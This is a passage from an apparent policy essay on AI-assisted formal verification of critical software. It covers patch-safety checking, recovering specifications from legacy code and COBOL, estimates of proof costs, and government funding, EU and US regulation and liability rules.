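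Dai and colleagues used SCRIBE to repair 13 of 14 real vulnerabilities in common command-line tools. In a separate trial, 18 people completed every patch they attempted with SCRIBE but only 3.7% without it. The success rate of three AI models, including GPT-5, rose from 0% without SCRIBE to 100% with it. *Match & Mend* (2025) describes a test closer to industrial equipment, in which its system repaired 126 of 131 vulnerabilities in firmware from 30 embedded devices. The repaired libraries passed their test suites, but nobody proved that the rest of their behaviour was unchanged.

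Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *VERIBIN*, give a precise definition of a patch that is safe to apply. Their example is a function that stores a value in an array:

```c
int data[1024];
int foo(int a, int b) {
    if (a >= 1024 || a < 0)    /* the patch adds: || a < 0 */
        return -1;
    data[a] = bar(b);
    return 0;
}
```

Before the patch, calling the function with *a* = −5 wrote to memory before the start of the array. Let *V*<sub>old</sub> be the set of inputs that the old function accepts and *V*<sub>new</sub> the set that the patched one accepts. The patch is safe to apply if

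$$V_{\text{new}} \subseteq V_{\text{old}} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{new}(x) = \text{old}(x) \ \text{ for every } x \in V_{\text{new}}$$

The comparison covers the value returned, writes to memory outside the function and calls to other functions. Here the old function accepts every *a* up to 1,023, including negative values, and the new one accepts only 0 to 1,023. Both do the same thing for values from 0 to 1,023, so the patch is safe.

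A patch can be "safe" in this sense without repairing the flaw. A patch that changed nothing would meet both conditions, and so would one that rejected every input. The owner still has to check that the attack fails and that normal commands work.

VeriBin compares the old and new binaries by working out what each path through the changed functions does. It could handle 86 of 125 patches and ran out of time or memory on most of the others. It classified 80 of the 86 correctly, taking an average of about 22 minutes per patch. It classified none of the 54 unsafe patches as safe, though with so few cases the true error rate could still be around 5%. VeriBin can miss a change if it misreads the structure of the binary or doesn't follow a loop far enough, so its results are less certain than a proof checked by Lean or Rocq. Some harmless patches, such as those that add a call to a logging function,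 need a person's judgement, which Wu and colleagues estimate takes about 15 minutes per patch.

VeriBin also flagged the backdoor in liblzma, because one function in the new binary made a call that the old version did not. An owner could run the same comparison on every update from a supplier.

DARPA's *Assured MicroPatching (AMP) Program* (2025) states that such proofs cut the time to test and deploy a patch from months to days, but gives no measurements. Earlier, Draper had said only that they should do so. The saving depends on whether certifiers accept a proof in place of repeated tests. One university team received $3.9 million over four years for its research, according to the University of California, Santa Barbara. The security company AIS, with partners including the engine maker Cummins, received $9 million to set and judge test problems on heavy-duty engine systems. Now that many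 of the tools are open source, an owner's main costs are expert time and testing on real equipment.

### Recovering a specification from old code

Few old systems have a written specification, so verifiers may have to work out the intended behaviour from the program. Galois's tool PATE avoids much of this work by using the original binary as the specification for the patched one. According to Bratus (2025), in *New kinds of tools for maintaining and sustaining software and firmware*, PATE reports the conditions under which the two binaries behave differently, in terms that an engineer without verification training can judge. PATE needs no model of the hardware, which helps with unusual devices.

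This works for small patches, but the old program's mistakes also become part of the specification. If a controller stops a pump whenever a tank reaches four metres, an engineer cannot tell from the code alone whether four metres is a safety limit or a temporary setting that someone forgot to remove.

*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) gives a real example from a shop's payment system. Formal analysis found ways the software could lose track of a payment, and a draft repair issued refunds automatically. The owner objected because the software had no way to restrict who issued refunds, so any employee could have done so. The rule that only authorised employees may issue refunds was not in the code, so no analysis of the code could have found it.

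### COBOL

Banks and government agencies have a different kind of old software. Many of their programs are in COBOL, a business language from 1959, and run on mainframes that their owners can still update. The obstacle to verifying them is that COBOL programs do not have one agreed meaning. Consider this fragment:

```cobol
01  AMOUNT   PIC 9(5)  VALUE 12345.
01  TOTAL    PIC 9(4)  COMP.
    ...
    MOVE AMOUNT TO TOTAL.
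```

The second line declares a number with four decimal digits but stores it in two bytes, which can hold values up to 65,535. Under one setting of IBM's compiler, the program drops the first digit and `TOTAL` becomes 2,345, while under another it becomes 12,345. A proof that an account balance is correct could hold under one setting and fail under the other.

Other vendors added their own extensions, and many programs also need preprocessors that the standard does not define. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* quotes the developers of a recent COBOL compiler, who warn that a compiler for the pure 1985 standard would reject most existing code. Each dialect needs its own formal semantics, and nobody has written a complete one. Researchers who tried in the 1990s said their work applied to only "40% of COBOL".

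Translating the programs into a newer language doesn't avoid the problem, because proving the translation equivalent requires a semantics for the original. An organisation could instead have AI write a semantics for only the features its own programs use, which would be a much smaller task than defining all of COBOL. It could then test that semantics against the vendor's compiler on many small programs, much as Andrews and Zhang tested their Lean copies of CPython's functions. But proofs of memory safety would achieve less than they do for C, because typical COBOL programs make little use of pointers. The costly mistakes are more likely to be in rules about interest, tax or benefits, and the people who knew why those rules were written that way may have retired.

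## Choosing what to verify first

Nobody can verify all critical software at once, even with AI, so someone has to decide which programs come first. A rough calculation helps. Suppose *N* systems depend on a component, attackers have a yearly chance *r* of breaking into each system through it, and a break-in does harm *h*. If a proof would stop a fraction *f* of these break-ins, and a fraction *a* of the systems run the verified version, the proof prevents yearly harm of about

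$$N \times r \times h \times f \times a$$

The best target is the one that prevents the most harm for the cost of its proof. Nobody knows *r* or *h* precisely, though *r* is clearly higher for code that handles input from strangers. The formula is still useful because one small factor can make the result small even when the others are large. For example, a replacement that stops 90% of break-ins but runs on only 2% of systems prevents 1.8% of the harm, while a weaker proof that stops half of the break-ins but covers the version that 80% of systems run prevents 40%.

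Bradley and Sastry choose libraries to translate into Rust by similar criteria: popularity, security importance, state of maintenance and difficulty of the work. One of their examples is dnsmasq, which helps devices find addresses on a network and is in most versions of Linux and many home routers. It had one main maintainer in 2017, when researchers disclosed buffer overflows that let attackers run code on devices using it.

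### Estimating the cost of a proof

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates the cost of a full correctness proof by extrapolating from seL4. If verifying *L* lines took *P* person-years, and AI makes the work *S* times faster, then verifying *n* lines takes

$$\text{effort} = \frac{P}{S}\left(\frac{n}{L}\right)^2$$

The square relationship between code length and effort comes from three findings, mostly from research on seL4. A specification's length is roughly proportional to the code's length, a proof's length grows with the square of the specification's length, and effort is proportional to the proof's length. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, describes the studies behind these findings. Proof length probably grows with the square because a program with twice as many operations also has about twice as many invariants, and every operation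 has to preserve every invariant.

With seL4's 20 person-years and about 10,000 lines, verifying 100,000 lines with a tenfold speed-up would take

$$\frac{20}{10} \times 10^2 = 200 \text{ person-years}$$

or five years for 40 people who never had to wait for one another. Solving the equation for *n* shows how much code a budget of *B* person-years can cover:

$$n = L\sqrt{\frac{BS}{P}}$$

For *B*, the essay uses 7,500 person-years, a 2008 estimate of the effort that went into writing the Linux kernel.

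| AI speed-up | Largest program for 7,500 person-years |
|---|---|
| none | 190,000 lines |
| 10 times | 610,000 lines |
| 100 times | 1.9 million lines |

The essay rounds these down to 100,000, 500,000 and 1 million lines. Because of the square root, a tenfold speed-up only roughly triples the size of program that people can verify. Linux now has about 40 million lines and would take 3.2 million person-years to verify even with a hundredfold speed-up.

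### Testing the estimate

The estimate relies on a single project, seL4. The essay uses it as the more cautious reference because it lists the verified compiler CompCert at 46,000 lines and only six person-years. Those figures would cut the estimated effort of verifying 100,000 lines without AI from 2,000 person-years to 28. But the 46,000 lines seem to include the proofs. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, counts 42,000 lines in CompCert's development, of which only about 6,000 are the compiler. With *L* = 6,000, the result is about 1,700 person-years, close to the estimate from seL4. This supports the starting point of the curve, but two programs of similar size aren't enough to test whether effort grows with the square of program size.

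A recent AI-assisted proof can be used to estimate *S*. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to help verify xv6, a small teaching operating system. The xv6 kernel has 6,657 lines, so the formula predicts 8.9 person-years without AI. The two of them took 102 days, or at most 0.56 person-years, including the time to build their framework. That implies a speed-up of at least 16.

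The xv6 proof covers some things that seL4's proofs do not, such as several processor cores running at once. One theorem covers the kernel's binary and several programs that run on it. It states, for example, that if a user types `echo hello world`, the computer can print only `hello world` or one of the listed errors. But nobody has proved that xv6 keeps one program's data secret from another, or that it ever responds. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also had to guide the agents closely, and their prompts were about three times as long as the paper.

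The speed-up may be larger in cryptography. Three people had spent five months verifying curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve cryptography. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports that an AI system wrote the internal specifications and proofs again in 11.4 hours, for $466.99. That is about 200 times faster, counting the three people's combined working hours. But the system received the contracts for the library's public functions, so this figure leaves out the work of deciding what the library should do.

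Leaving that work out matters more as proofs get cheaper. Suppose writing the specification takes 10% of a project's time, and AI makes only the other 90% a hundred times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.1 + 0.9/100} \approx 9$$

Specifications can be long, too. *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (2012) cites a case in which 2,500 words and symbols of C code needed 7,700 of annotations, and reports a similar ratio for Microsoft's Hyper-V. AI can draft specifications, but people still have to check them.

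For weaker properties, the formula probably overestimates the cost. Anthropic and Theorem proved crash freedom for parts of 123 libraries in a few weeks. The specification, "the program never crashes", is the same length for a large library as for a small one. The agents still have to find an invariant for each loop, so the cost rises with the amount of code, but perhaps not with its square.

These easier proofs can also miss more bugs. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes a small library whose fuzz test opens an input, reads from it once and closes it. The proof based on this test succeeds, although the library has an out-of-bounds read that depends on what earlier calls did. Anyone who picks a library because the proof based on its fuzz test is easy should therefore check that the test uses the library as real programs do.

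Dividing a program into modules could also reduce the cost of full correctness. If a program consists of *k* equal modules that people can verify separately, the effort is

$$k \times \frac{P}{S}\left(\frac{n}{kL}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{k} \times \frac{P}{S}\left(\frac{n}{L}\right)^2$$

Splitting 100,000 lines into 200 modules of 500 lines would reduce the verification effort without AI from 2,000 person-years to 10. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) gives this as a reason for LionsOS's small modules. The calculation assumes that the interfaces between modules are simple and that combining the proofs takes no effort. Donaldson quotes members of the seL4 project who found that interfaces were rarely small or stable. The formula is therefore most believable for full correctness proofs of large programs whose parts depend heavily on one another, as they do in a lot of existing C code.

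### How much critical code is unsafe

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) keeps a list of open-source projects it considers critical. CISA and partner agencies in the United States, Australia and Canada examined 172 of them in *Exploring Memory Safety in Critical Open Source Projects* (2024). They found that 52% contained code in a memory-unsafe language, and such languages made up 55% of all lines of code.

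The unsafe percentage of lines is probably an overestimate. The five largest repositories include the Linux kernel and two others, `kvm` and `linux-yocto-contrib`, with at least 25 million lines each. The KVM hypervisor has only about 150,000 lines, so its repository must contain a copy of the kernel, and `linux-yocto-contrib` probably does too. Counting the kernel once would lower the unsafe share to a little under half. The totals also include test code that attackers never reach.

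The distribution across projects is more useful for choosing targets. The median project has about 310,000 lines, which would take 1,900 person-years to verify fully with a tenfold speed-up. But the median number of unsafe lines is only 25, and three-quarters of projects have fewer than about 136,000. Much of the memory-safety problem is therefore in a minority of projects. Owners of the others still need to check the libraries they use. CISA checked three projects written in memory-safe languages, and each depended on components written in unsafe ones.

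### Comparing the proposed targets

The table applies the formula, with a tenfold speed-up, to programs discussed in *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*.

| Target | Lines | Person-years | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | 50,000 | 50 | separates customers' programs in Amazon's cloud |
| zlib | 55,000 | 60 | compresses data in Linux, OpenSSH and many devices |
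| libcurl | 149,000 | 440 | transfers data over the internet on billions of devices |
| KVM | 150,000 | 450 | separates virtual machines for several large cloud providers |
| SQLite | 156,000 | 490 | stores data in phones and browsers |
| Chrome | 50 million | 50 million | runs code from any website a user visits |

Small differences in line counts matter because the formula squares the count. The study of CHERI and MTE on six databases reported 404,000 lines for SQLite, which would raise the estimate to about 3,300 person-years.

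Firecracker and KVM are hypervisors, programs that run virtual machines and keep them apart. A flaw in one can let a customer read other customers' data on the same computer, so the harm from each break-in is high. KVM is written in C, so a proof of memory safety alone would be valuable. Firecracker is already written in Rust, so a new proof should concentrate on isolation between customers.

Parsers and compression libraries score well on almost every factor. They are common, handle untrusted files and often have a published format to serve as a specification. But the part of a library with the most elegant theorem may not be the part that most needs verifying. In the Lean port of zlib, the proofs covered compression and decompression, but *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes flaws in the archive parser and Lean's runtime. A project with limited money should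 start with the code that reads lengths and offsets chosen by the sender.

libcurl also handles data from strangers. SQLite often runs queries written by the application's own developers, so its exposure depends more on how each application uses it. Both are realistic targets for crash freedom, but a full specification of SQLite would have to define the meaning of every query it accepts.

Browsers are among the most exposed programs, but they are far too large to verify in full. Their developers can verify individual components instead, as Mozilla did for Firefox when it adopted code from HACL*, a verified cryptographic library.

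Donaldson proposes verifying the software that runs language models for users, because many businesses and governments now depend on it. A failure could leak one user's data to another whose request is running on the same graphics processor. His project, Keystone, aims to prove that fast software for running a model computes the same function as a simple mathematical description of that model.

That description is less simple than it sounds, because computer arithmetic depends on the order of operations. In ordinary 64-bit floating point,

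$$(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16} = 0 \quad\text{but}\quad (10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1 = 1$$

Fast code often changes the order of arithmetic operations, which can change the result slightly through rounding, so the specification has to state how much error is acceptable. Correct answers also don't guarantee privacy. Software that serves a language model may save work by reusing calculations for prompts that begin with the same text, and a quicker reply could then reveal that another user had sent that text. A proof that users are isolated from each other would have to cover this timing side channel separately.

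In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance among ways of improving AI security, below better sharing of incident information and detailed permissions for AI agents. The ranking covers only AI security, and several of the paper's authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations, including the one on verification.

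Proof checkers are small, and a bug in one can undermine many proofs at once. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann suggests verifying them because people will soon rely on huge numbers of AI-written proofs. The bug that Trail of Bits used for its false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Donaldson is not fully convinced that bugs in verification tools are very dangerous in practice. An attacker who exploits one still needs to get people to install a program with a false proof. That makes proof checkers less urgent than code that strangers can attack directly, but verifying them takes little work, and one checker, con-leche, already has a proof.

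### What stops people from using verified software

A verified replacement may be slower, since developers often leave out optimisations that are hard to prove correct. It may also have different functions from the program it replaces, the problem that limited the use of miTLS. Some verified code needs an unusual compiler or doesn't support every platform, so its users have to change how they build their software. Their engineers may be unable to debug code in an unfamiliar style. Operators of critical infrastructure are often reluctant to install even urgent patches, let alone a new program.

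Most of these obstacles disappear if the proof is about the program people already use. The AI system that verified curve25519-dalek did not change the code that runs, so the library's users keep the same speed and functions and don't need to know anything about proofs. Verifying existing code may be the most important practical effect of AI-written proofs, because human verifiers often wrote new programs designed to be easy to verify. If the proof attempt exposes a bug, users still have to install the fix.

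Keeping proofs up to date remains a problem in either case. After the seL4 team added one feature, called reply capabilities, verifying the kernel again took about a person-year, according to Donaldson. Twenty such changes would take about as much work as the original proof, which is 20 person-years in the cost formula, and a popular library might have that many in a year.

Proofs by automatic solvers can fail after an edit that does not change the program's meaning. A solver uses rules of thumb to decide which facts to try, and renaming a variable or reordering some statements can change those choices so that it runs out of time. Donaldson cites Amazon engineers who had this problem with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It delayed releases of their verified authorisation software, which decides who may do what.

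AI should help a great deal here. An agent can repair a broken proof, adjust the solver's settings or connect the verifier to a company's build system. It can also help newcomers, as when Donaldson completed a sizeable proof in Lean without having used it before. But he expects AI assistance to leave fewer people with deep expertise. Projects will still need some of those people when a proof fails after an update, because the cause may be a new bug or a specification that no longer describes what users want.

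### When to choose something cheaper

Translation into Rust usually costs much less than a full proof. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* puts the cost of seL4 at about $350 per line. In the formula, the cost per line rises with program size, reaching about $4,100 at 100,000 lines, or $41 with a hundredfold speed-up. The Great Refactor's budget for translation is $1 per line. In 2024, Wallach told *IT Brew* that converting 99% of C code automatically could make a rewrite a hundred times cheaper. In 2026, the computing for Bun's translation from Zig to Rust cost $0.31 per line at public prices.

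If a large C program's worst flaws are memory errors and its users can tolerate an occasional crash, the owner should therefore translate it into a memory-safe language or compile it with Fil-C before paying for a full correctness proof. Proving that the existing code can't crash may be a better choice if the owner can't easily test a translation. Full proofs are easier to justify for small programs that rarely change, especially if a logic error could expose a key or let one cloud customer read another's data.

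Checking a design can also be worthwhile when the code is too large to verify. Donaldson and his colleagues did this for two languages used to program graphics processors. They used a tool called Alloy to examine every example up to a certain size, and found faults in the languages' official rules. All the faults appeared in fairly small examples, but such a search cannot rule out others in larger ones.

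The effort of translating code to Rust is not wasted if a proof becomes practical later. Bradley and Sastry regard Rust as an ideal intermediate step towards formal verification, because the compiler has already established memory safety outside the `unsafe` blocks and a later proof can be mainly about what the program is supposed to do.

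## Government programmes, regulation and liability

A proof may never be written even if it would prevent far more harm than it costs, because the people who would benefit are often not the ones who would have to pay for it. Governments can fund proofs, advise companies, regulate products, or hold companies liable for the damage their faulty software causes.

### Why companies verify too little

Software licences usually disclaim responsibility for damage, so much of the harm from a vulnerability falls on customers and on people who never chose the product. Buyers also have trouble telling a secure program from an insecure one. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) cites widespread vulnerabilities and users' lack of information as reasons for regulating.

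Suppose a company sells a program to 10,000 customers. Each year there is a 4% chance that attackers exploit a flaw in it and cause $100 million of harm, and a proof would prevent three-quarters of these attacks. Over ten years, the proof would save an average of

$$0.04 \times \$100\text{ million} \times 0.75 \times 10 = \$30\text{ million}$$

If verifying a program would prevent $30 million of harm, and the proof and its upkeep cost $5 million, society gains $25 million. But if the company bears only 10% of the harm, through emergency repairs and lost sales, it would spend $5 million to save $3 million, so it has no financial reason to verify the program.

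At its current cost, the proof is worth paying for only if the company bears more than a sixth of the harm. A law that raised the company's share from 10% to 20% would make the proof worthwhile, as would a grant of slightly over $2 million or an AI system that wrote and maintained the proof for less than $3 million. Customers could also fund the proof by paying more for a verified version. If they bear the other 90% of the harm, the proof saves each of them $2,700 on average, and the company would need to charge each only slightly over $200 more. But customers would have to know that the theorem covers the attacks they care about, and few can judge that.

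If the program is a free open-source library, there is no seller to raise the price or bear part of the harm. Each of the 10,000 companies that use it would gain $3,000 from the proof, so none will spend $5 million on it alone, and each does best by letting the others pay (free-riding). Before Heartbleed, the foundation behind OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations, although a large share of the web depended on its work. Afterwards, 13 technology companies pledged $3.9 million over three years to support OpenSSL and similar projects. Bradley and Sastry's estimate of Heartbleed's cleanup cost is more than 100 times the amount pledged.

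Companies get some of the benefit of formal verification themselves. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* argues that programs with fewer defects need less maintenance, so formal methods can lower costs as well as improve security. That helps explain why Amazon verified code that it runs on its own servers, where it pays for the failures. This incentive is weaker for a library that thousands of companies use and nobody owns.

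### ARIA's £20 million call

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals published in May, supports the public-good argument by estimating that cyberattacks cost the world several trillion pounds a year, and that 30–40% of this comes from attacks on code that don't involve phishing or compromised suppliers. A robust defence would therefore be worth at least a trillion pounds a year. Estimates of the total cost of cybercrime are notoriously rough, and no set of proofs will stop all such attacks, but the call would pay for itself by preventing 0.002% of that trillion in a single year.

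ARIA planned to give three to six "blue teams" about £2.5–3.5 million each to build and verify software components for practical use. One independent red team would receive £2–3 million to attack all the components. In each eight-week cycle, a blue team spends six weeks building a component and proving that it meets a stated specification. The red team then attacks it for one week, and the blue team spends the last week studying the results and choosing its next target with ARIA.

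The short cycles let ARIA choose harder targets as AI improves. The red team can watch the blue teams' work throughout, so it starts its week knowing the design and the assumptions behind the proofs. But testers in DARPA's HACMS programme had six weeks, and ARIA's red team has to divide its one week among several systems. Failing to break a component in one cycle is therefore weak evidence that it is secure. Repeated failures, on harder targets and with better AI tools, would be more convincing.

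The budget also shows how the cost of verification is changing. ARIA expected a blue team to have two to four people and spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. Eight cycles fit between September 2026 and the end of November 2027, so computing could cost £1.6 million, about half of a typical award.

According to its *Safeguarded AI* web page, ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It had planned fewer projects, so some awards are probably smaller. A second round opened on 4 September, and ARIA was due to notify applicants on 30 November, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The first eight-week cycle was due to end in late October, so it is too early to judge the results.

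ARIA originally planned to develop AI systems that could safely manage infrastructure such as energy networks. Leading AI models improved faster than it had expected, so it changed the programme and cancelled a plan to award £18 million to a single organisation to develop its own machine-learning methods. Teams can now use any available AI. Research projects often end with a paper and a prototype that nobody installs, so ARIA judges applicants partly on whether they can get their software into wide use, and offers introductions to operators of critical infrastructure. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann compares the task with the work that prevented computer failures at the start of the year 2000. But the owners of those computers knew the deadline and would have suffered if they had missed it, whereas many software makers would suffer little from an attack on their customers.

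### Other public funding for proofs

Governments have also paid for much of the progress on seL4. Proofcraft's *News* (2026) credits continued support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre for the confidentiality proof on 64-bit Arm processors. Germany's Cyberagentur, which funds security research, is supporting the work on running a separate copy of the kernel on each processor core. In the United States, DARPA is paying to bring the proof of the mixed-criticality version to 64-bit Arm.

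seL4 is open source, so each of these governments pays for proofs that all the others can use. A single country could reasonably wait for the rest, and the fact that several have contributed anyway probably reflects their own military and infrastructure needs. Nobody has to buy a licence to benefit, which is good for adoption but leaves little income for maintaining the proofs when a grant ends.

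The DARPA money comes from PROVERS, a programme that aims to make proof tools usable by ordinary engineers while a product is still changing. If it succeeds, companies could keep their proofs up to date without employing many specialists. DARPA also funds translation tools under TRACTOR, whose participants include Aarno Labs (2025).

Britain took a different approach with CHERI. Its Digital Security by Design programme, which began in 2019, put £70 million of public money into the technology, and industry contributed more. Without the programme, Arm would have had little reason to make the Morello prototype, because chip makers don't want to build a processor that no software supports, and software companies don't want to adapt their programs until the processor is on sale. The programme funded the boards and the adapted software at the same time. CHERI does not yet have a large market, and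 commercial chips remain scarce.

### American guidance on memory safety

American agencies have mostly relied on advice. The National Security Agency (NSA) recommended memory-safe languages in November 2022. In December 2023, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and agencies from allied countries asked software makers to publish roadmaps for eliminating memory-safety flaws from their products.

The White House report *Back to the Building Blocks*, from February 2024, recommended formal methods alongside memory-safe languages and protective hardware. It suggests that developers can apply formal methods by running tools such as model checkers on their own code or by building on components that others have already verified. Using verified components is economical because a single proof of a popular component can benefit every product that contains it. The report also notes that some satellite software cannot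 use memory-safe languages that rely on garbage collection.

None of these documents created a legal duty. CISA and the FBI came closest in *Product Security Bad Practices*, first published in October 2024. They called it dangerous to start a new product for critical infrastructure in a memory-unsafe language when a memory-safe one is readily available. They also asked makers of existing products to publish a memory-safety roadmap by 1 January 2026, but set no penalty for missing the date.

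Companies that sold software to the US federal government had to attest that they followed secure development practices, under rules based on a 2021 executive order. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to demand evidence for these attestations. President Trump removed that requirement in June 2025, and the White House said the process had put compliance checklists ahead of real investment in security. In January 2026 the White House budget office also withdrew the general attestation requirement and let each agency decide what to ask of its suppliers.

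The technical advice has outlasted the purchasing rules. In June 2025, under the Trump administration, CISA and the NSA published new guidance that recommends memory-safe languages, starting with new code and the most exposed components. It is hard to show that such guidance has changed much. The best-documented success with memory-safe languages is Android, where Google added support for Rust in 2021, before the NSA first recommended such languages. The advice is probably most useful to engineers who already want to change languages and have to persuade their managers.

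### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. A company that breaks its main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Its security requirements apply from 11 December 2027. A product already on the market by then has to meet them only if its maker changes it substantially, but the reporting duty covers older products too. The act therefore does little for a controller that a factory installed in 2015 and will use until 2035. *The Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide from cyberresilienceact.eu, lists further exclusions, such as medical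 devices, cars and certified aviation products, which have their own rules.

The act requires companies to find and patch vulnerabilities but leaves proof optional. Its main requirements, which the preamble describes as "technology-neutral", do not mention proofs. Products must have a level of security appropriate to the risks and must reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". A company that sold a device with OpenSSL in 2013 would have met the second condition despite Heartbleed, because nobody had found the flaw yet. After its discovery, the company would have had to supply an update.

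AI could make the condition harder to meet. If a company searches its product with an AI system and finds 200 exploitable flaws, it can't sell the product until it has fixed them. The act also requires regular and effective security tests, so the company can't avoid the problem by not looking. As such searches become cheap, releasing old C code may require many rounds of repairs, which would make removing whole classes of flaws look cheaper. Manufacturers must also provide free security updates throughout the product's support period, normally at least five years. This increases the company's share of the harm, which was too small in the numerical example.

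### Whether proofs and safe languages count

Most manufacturers will show that a product complies by using harmonised standards, technical documents that the EU accepts as evidence. They can use other methods and explain them in the product's documentation, as the compliance firm Sorena points out. But according to the testing company FORCE Technology, makers of 19 types of "important" product, including operating systems, can assess their own products only if they use a harmonised standard. Otherwise, they must involve an outside assessor.

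ETSI's *Essential cybersecurity requirements for operating systems* (2026), a draft from one of Europe's official standards bodies, includes a requirement called "Mitigate memory safety errors", with its own assessment procedure. It distinguishes 16 uses, from a Bluetooth speaker to a server shared by many untrusted people, and sets out the protections each one needs. Because the requirement is to mitigate these errors rather than eliminate them, the maker of an operating system written in C should still be able to comply. Even so, memory safety, which had been a matter of American advice, is now part of a European standard that has consequences for companies that ignore it.

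On 13 August, ETSI released final drafts of 17 standards covering products such as routers and firewalls (Infosecurity Magazine, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support Cyber Resilience Act*). Approval was expected between September and November 2026 (CADE, *ETSI opens approval process for 17 standards*). The standard on general security requirements is due by 30 October 2027 (CRA Guide), six weeks before those requirements apply. If it is finished only then, companies that wait for the final text will not have time to rewrite their software or prove it correct.

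ETSI is also drafting a separate specification, TS 104 198, that would let buyers compare different approaches to memory safety. It has five levels, described by Eftimakis, in *A new ETSI standard could rewrite the memory-safety debate*:

| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 0 | basic development practices in a memory-unsafe language |
| 1 | code review, analysis tools and fuzzing |
| 2 | memory safety enforced by a safe language, formal methods or protective hardware or software |
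| 3 | the same for dependencies that the organisation can control |
| 4 | memory safety of the whole system, including its trusted base |

A web server written in Rust that passes its traffic to a C library could reach level 2 and still leak a key through that library. Level 3 would close this gap if the organisation can replace or protect the library. The scale also separates methods that always stop an error from those that stop it with some probability, which favours CHERI over memory tagging. Eftimakis, who works for the CHERI Alliance, presents CHERI as the most practical route to the highest level, but makers of verified or Rust software might disagree.

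The levels measure only memory safety, so a library with a proof of full functional correctness and one merely translated into safe Rust could both be at level 2. That makes sense for a memory-safety standard, but a buyer who needs protection against logic errors will have to ask for it separately.

### The EU's new liability law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law and explicitly counts software as a product, whether built into a device, downloaded or provided as an online service.

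Under this law, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. Suppose a buffer overflow lets a criminal switch off the heating in someone's house during a cold week, and the pipes burst. The owner could claim the cost of the damage from the heating controller's maker. The maker could not reduce the payment by blaming the criminal or avoid it with a clause in the licence. If the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage, the court would presume that it was defective. Violating the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore lead to compensation claims as well as a fine.

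However, the directive covers only some harms. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss or corruption of personal data files. Companies cannot claim, and purely financial losses and breaches of privacy do not qualify. Most victims of Heartbleed would have received nothing, because the flaw exposed secrets without destroying anything. A hospital could not use the directive to recover the cost of a week without computers, although a patient physically harmed as a result might have a claim. The directive therefore gives the makers of door locks and medical devices a stronger reason to verify their software than it gives the makers of databases.

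Makers can still avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. This defence used to be plausible for an obscure memory error that had survived years of expert review. It will be much harder to argue if an AI system that anyone can use finds the error in an afternoon for a few dollars.

A proof would help a company show that its product was not defective, but would not automatically protect it from liability. The court would decide whether the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect, and a device can meet its specification and still be dangerous.

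### American proposals for a safe harbour

American law makes it difficult to recover losses from a software company. Courts usually enforce contractual limits on liability, and they often reject negligence claims when the only damage is financial. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The cause was an out-of-bounds read in C++ code. Delta Air Lines put its losses at $500 million, while CrowdStrike argued that its contract with Delta capped its liability at less than $10 million. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed Delta to pursue a claim of gross negligence, which could allow it to recover more than the cap.

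The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up, recommended a law making companies that assemble final products liable for vulnerabilities they knew about and had not patched. Brookings observes that some formal methods could give courts a more objective standard of care. But the commission's proposal would not have required companies to use formal methods, since it covered only flaws that someone had already found.

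The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 proposed a broader duty of care. Software companies would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions, and a safe harbour would protect those that followed a recognised set of secure development practices from lawsuits. Congress has not passed such a law. Some states, starting with Ohio in 2018, give businesses a defence against data-breach claims if they follow an accepted security framework. Those laws protect companies that hold personal data and don't set a standard for the software they buy.

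American negligence law has an old test that fits the choice between proof and patching. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent:

$$B < P \times L$$

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the loss. In the numerical example, the proof costs $5 million and prevents $30 million in harm on average, so a company with a duty to its customers would be negligent if it did not verify the program. Following common practice would not necessarily be a defence. In 1932 Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though few tugs carried radios at the time.

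When verification cost hundreds of dollars per line, *B* was far too high for this argument to apply to ordinary software. AI is lowering *B* and, by making attacks cheaper, raising *P*. A duty of care would therefore become stricter over time without a new law. This would spare legislators from having to predict the technology, but companies would find it hard to know in advance what the law requires of them.

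A safe harbour would provide some of that certainty. It would work best if it depended on the property a company has proved, and not only on its development process. For example, a company that publishes a checked proof of memory safety for the exact binary it sells could be protected from claims about memory errors, but not from claims about stolen passwords or logic errors. This would reward useful proofs without treating "verified" software as safe in every way.

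### Procurement and insurance

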